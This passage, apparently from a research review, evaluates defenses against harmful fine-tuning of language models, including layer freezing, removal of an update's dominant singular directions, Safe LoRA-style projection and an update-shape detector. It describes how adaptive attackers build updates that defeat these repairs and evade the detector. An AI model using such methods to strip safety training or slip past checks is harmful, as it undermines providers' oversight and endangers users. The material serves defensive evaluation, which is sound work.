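| OLMo 2 13B | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
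| Yi 1.5 9B | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Refusals disappeared in all six models. In the frozen Llama model, they returned only when Lee and colleagues replaced activations at layer 27 or 28, so the damage had moved. Training had compensated by making larger changes to the unfrozen layers. Therefore, even if refusals can be restored at a given layer, protecting the layers up to that point may not preserve them.

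The last two columns are a little more encouraging because freezing reduced unsafe answers in every model, and by a lot in OLMo 2 13B. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network barely reduced them. Many of the additional safe answers repeated the request and then warned that it was illegal or unethical, which doesn't count as a refusal. Which layers are frozen does matter, but fine-tuning can still cause harm without changing those layers.

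The defense worked much better against fewer harmful examples. With five, the frozen Llama model still refused 91–96% of harmful requests, compared with 0–5% when nothing was frozen. The defense still worked at ten examples but had failed by 25. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei et al., 2024) had reported a similar pattern with harmless instructions as the training data. Freezing the two thirds of the weights most important to safety reduced the attack success rate from 53% to 23% after ten examples, but only from 94% to 89% after 100.

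Guo and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why protecting the refusal mechanism isn't enough. They estimated how strongly each layer of a model favored refusing or complying, before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal appeared earlier and grew stronger. Adding a fixed refusal-style opening halved the attack success rate without changing the weights. If harmful fine-tuning works the same way, it can leave refusal largely intact and outweigh it by adding a stronger signal to comply.

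### Removing an update's strongest directions

A defender who has the finished update doesn't need to guess where the harm will be. Lee and colleagues removed the top two singular directions from every matrix of a harmful update. After short training of the attention matrices alone, this restored refusals to between 76% and 100% in four models. The repaired models refused under 1% of harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous. Removing two random directions restored refusals to at most 26%.

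The comparison with random directions isn't fair, so this is weaker evidence for concentration than it looks. In Llama updates of this kind, the top two directions held about 69% of the energy, while two chosen at random from the update's 16 would hold an average of 12.5%. Removing the top two therefore leaves an update with about 56% of its original length, compared with about 94% after removing two random ones. Refusals might have returned because the update became much smaller, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. A matched control would multiply the whole update by 0.56, giving it the same length as the repaired one without changing its direction.

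On Llama, the repair also worked less well when training lasted longer and covered more of the model's matrices. The fourth column gives the estimated length left after removal, calculated from the average length and energy share.

| Passes through the data | Energy in top two directions | Length of update | Length left after removal | Refusals after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 85% |
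| 2 | 55% | 0.32 | 0.22 | 79% |
| 3 | 59% | 0.47 | 0.30 | 71% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 41% |
| 8 | 61% | 0.70 | 0.44 | 34% |

As training continued, the top two directions held a growing share of the update's energy, but removing them became less effective as a repair. The rest of the update had tripled in length and become harmful on its own. A high concentration of energy in the top directions therefore doesn't mean that removing them will work.

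An adaptive attacker defeated the repair completely with an update whose top two directions held only 15% of the energy, close to the minimum for an update with 16 directions. After the repair, the model still refused nothing and gave unsafe answers 94–98% of the time. The remainder of this update was about as long as the remainder after two passes of ordinary training, when the repair restored 79% of refusals. The difference must therefore come from what the remaining directions do, not from their combined length.

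So an update can be harmful without having a few dominant directions, even if ordinary training tends to produce them. It can also be harmful while containing little of the refusal direction. The harmful updates that Lee and colleagues examined contained 2.1 to 2.5 times as much of the refusal direction as of a random direction, which is still a tiny part of the whole update.

Two of three runs still lost their refusals when the repair removed the top two directions throughout training, instead of once at the end. With the top four removed, a single run kept its refusal rate at 96%, but the finished update was about 28 times shorter than normal. Such a filter may prevent harm mainly by limiting how much the model learns.

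### Projection or shrinkage?

The same concern applies to defenses that project an update onto an alignment subspace. Lee and colleagues tested a projection modeled on Safe LoRA. The projection left 8% to 17% of an update's length. As a control, they shrank each matrix's update to the same length without changing its direction. The second adaptive attack in the table consists of the two runs in which the model had lost its refusals despite repeated top-two removal.

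| Update to repair | Refusals after projection | Refusals after equal shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, all adapted matrices | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| Ordinary training, attention only | 80–94% | 28–70% |
| First adaptive attack | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| Second adaptive attack | 92–94% | 92–94% |

The projection did better than shrinkage against ordinary training, so the choice of directions helped there. That choice made no difference against the two adaptive attacks. The updates from both attacks were already small, and shrinking them further was enough to restore refusals.

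The adaptive attackers had prepared for top-two removal, not for this projection, so the table doesn't show how the projection would perform against someone who had trained with it in mind. The table also omits task performance, but Qwen's small improvement in math under Safe LoRA is what we would expect from a defense that works largely by shrinking updates.

Matched controls are practical even for defenses that act at every training step. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) describes a projection defense for a different problem, in which a model learns from its own judgments. One of its controls rescales each ordinary update to the length of the corresponding defended update, and another projects updates using random directions. The same design would help show how much defenses such as AsFT benefit from making updates smaller.

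### Five checks for a defense

Lee and colleagues draw five recommendations from these failures:

1. **Tell the attacker about the defense.** Both layer freezing and top-two removal ended with no refusals once the attacker knew about them.
2. **Report the range in which it works.** Freezing protected Llama against five harmful examples but not 100, so a test at either amount alone would be misleading.
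3. **Test harmless requests too.** One attempt to restore the refusal direction in Qwen's activations raised refusals of harmful requests to 98%, but the model then refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
4. **Compare it with a matched control.** Equal shrinkage reproduced everything the projection achieved against the adaptive attacks.
5. **Give the defender a warning sign.** A defender needs some way to tell when the defense has failed.

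For the fifth, they built a detector that measures how evenly an update spreads its energy across directions. They set its threshold on 75 benign fine-tunes of Llama, allowing about 5% false alarms. It flagged only 3 of the 14 updates that top-two removal had failed to repair. All three came from the first adaptive attacker, whose updates spread their energy far more evenly than any benign one. Ten of the eleven it missed came from ordinary training and had normal singular values.

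The safety-anchor defense meets the second check reasonably well, since Lu and colleagues varied the proportion of harmful data and the training length. It has not been tested against the first check. A suitable control for the fourth would apply the same penalty to harmless prompts, to find out whether the anchors need to be harmful.

### Where a subspace defense can still help

The prospects for defending openly released models are poor, because even defenses built into the weights tend to weaken with further training. Zloczower and colleagues tested six such defenses on four models by continuing to train on harmful data. All 72 defended models ended up more harmful than at release. However, one defense kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities, so the defenses sometimes hindered attackers.

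A provider with a hostile customer is in a better position because it can inspect the finished update. Across a wide range of attempts, the first adaptive attacker never produced an update that both defeated the repair and evaded the detector. The ordinary updates that evaded the detector would probably fail a simple test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests. But a backdoor could pass that test, and Lee and colleagues didn't include backdoors. In this situation, a subspace filter is at most one of several layers of protection.

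Freezing the lower layers works best when a customer includes some harmful examples by accident. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples, five of them harmful. With the lower layers frozen, the model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests, compared with 0–10% without freezing, and it learned most of the intended task. With 15 harmful examples, refusals fell to 8–14%, so even when the contamination is accidental, the provider needs a rough idea of how much of the data could be harmful.

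Removing an update's top four directions worked at higher levels of contamination, restoring refusals to 98–100% in all nine runs with 5% to 35% harmful data. The loss in task performance is harder to judge because it depends on the measure. When Lee and colleagues removed only as many directions as each run required, the model kept 98% of its improvement in predicting reference answers but only 28% of its improvement in writing similar answers.
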